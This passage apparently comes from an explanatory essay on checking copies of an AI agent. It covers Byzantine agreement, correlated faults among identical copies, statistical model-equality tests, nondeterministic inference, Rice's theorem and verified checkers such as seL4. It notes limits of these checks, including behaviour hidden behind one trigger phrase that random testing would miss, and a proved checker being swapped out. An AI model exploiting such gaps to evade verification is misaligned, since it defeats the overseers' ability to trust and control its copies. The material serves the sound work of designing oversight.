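Without an outside checker, the copies have to agree by exchanging messages, and a faulty copy may send conflicting messages to different copies. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. They showed that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* members with such faults.

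A group of three copies can't tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose copy C announces its verdict on a new file. Copy A hears "accept" from C, but copy B reports that C said "reject". Either C told them different things or B is misreporting. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell which copy is faulty.

A fourth copy, D, solves the problem. A, B and D send one another the verdict they received from C, and each takes the majority of the three reports. If B is faulty, A and D still agree on the verdict C sent. If C is faulty, A, B and D all have the same three reports and so reach the same decision. With signed messages, B couldn't misreport C's verdict without forging C's signature, and three copies would be enough if messages arrived on time.

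By the 3*f* + 1 rule, 100 copies can tolerate 33 faulty ones. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being faulty, the chance of 34 or more faulty copies is less than 1 in 10⁴¹. But if there is a 1% chance that all 100 inherited the same fault, the vote fails 1% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only when at most *f* copies are faulty.

In 1999, Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published a fast method for Byzantine agreement. They advised giving each machine different software, a different password and a different administrator so that failures would stay independent under attack. Identical copies of one agent would meet none of these conditions unless somebody arranged it.

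In August 2020, most machines on a test network for the cryptocurrency Ethereum ran the same program, Prysm, which set its clock by averaging the times from several servers. One server was wrong by a day, so the clocks on all the Prysm machines jumped by hours together, and the network went for days without reaching final agreement.

### Testing whether two models behave the same

An operator who accepts compressed weights has to compare behaviour, because compression changes the hash. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one mismatch proves little. The tester collects many answers from each model and checks whether the two sets could plausibly have come from the same source.

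*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, describes a test for whether two sets of answers came from the same model. If answers within each set resemble each other more than they resemble answers in the other set, the models probably differ. The researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released.

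Testing a copy on random prompts is good at finding broad changes but bad at finding rare ones. If the copy behaves correctly on 3,000 random prompts, the tester can be about 95% confident that it goes wrong on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such prompts. A change that appears only after one particular phrase would almost certainly go unnoticed.

#### Repeating a calculation that varies

A tester can get stronger evidence by repeating the copy's calculation on a trusted machine. But machines that work correctly often give slightly different results, because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

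The order of a model's calculations can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. After the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

Another approach allows for the small differences. In *DiFR* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues had the provider and the tester use the same random numbers to choose each word. An honest provider's words then nearly always match the tester's, and the few mismatches occur where two choices were almost tied. Given 300 tokens (the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time), the method could identify a model compressed to 4 bits with almost perfect accuracy.

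This works only if the tester has a sound copy of the model and a sound machine to run it on.

#### Rice's theorem

No behavioural test can work for every program. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide any property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do.

No test can always determine whether a program behaves exactly like the original agent. If one could, it could also determine whether any program P eventually finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. We would write a new program that runs P, ignores its output, and then behaves like the agent. The new program matches the agent only if P finishes, so testing for a match would show whether P finishes.

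Rice's theorem still allows many useful checks. A checker can always compare two files bit by bit, because this tests the text of a program and not its behaviour. Programmers can also prove facts about particular programs. A language model that reads a limited amount of text and calculates one token always finishes, so in principle a tester could try every input. In practice there are too many inputs to try, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. An agent that can write and run its own programs is much closer to the general case that the theorem covers.

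### Machine-checked proofs

For a small, fixed program such as a checker, a mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009, its developers completed a proof that the code meets its specification, and a computer checked every step. The verification took about 20 person-years.

A proof might also show something much narrower, such as that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the program does everything its users expect.

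A proof shows only that a checker meets its specification. If the specification tells the checker to compare each copy with its parent, even a proved checker will pass corruption inherited from the parent. The program that checks the proof could also be faulty, but it can be small, and several groups can write their own versions and run them on the same proof.

The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled binary, so it no longer relied on the compiler being correct, but it still assumed a correct processor.

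A proof that a checker is correct does not show which program a machine is running. Establishing that requires some form of measurement, such as attestation. If someone replaces a proved checker but leaves its proof in place, the proof is still valid for the old code, which is no longer running.
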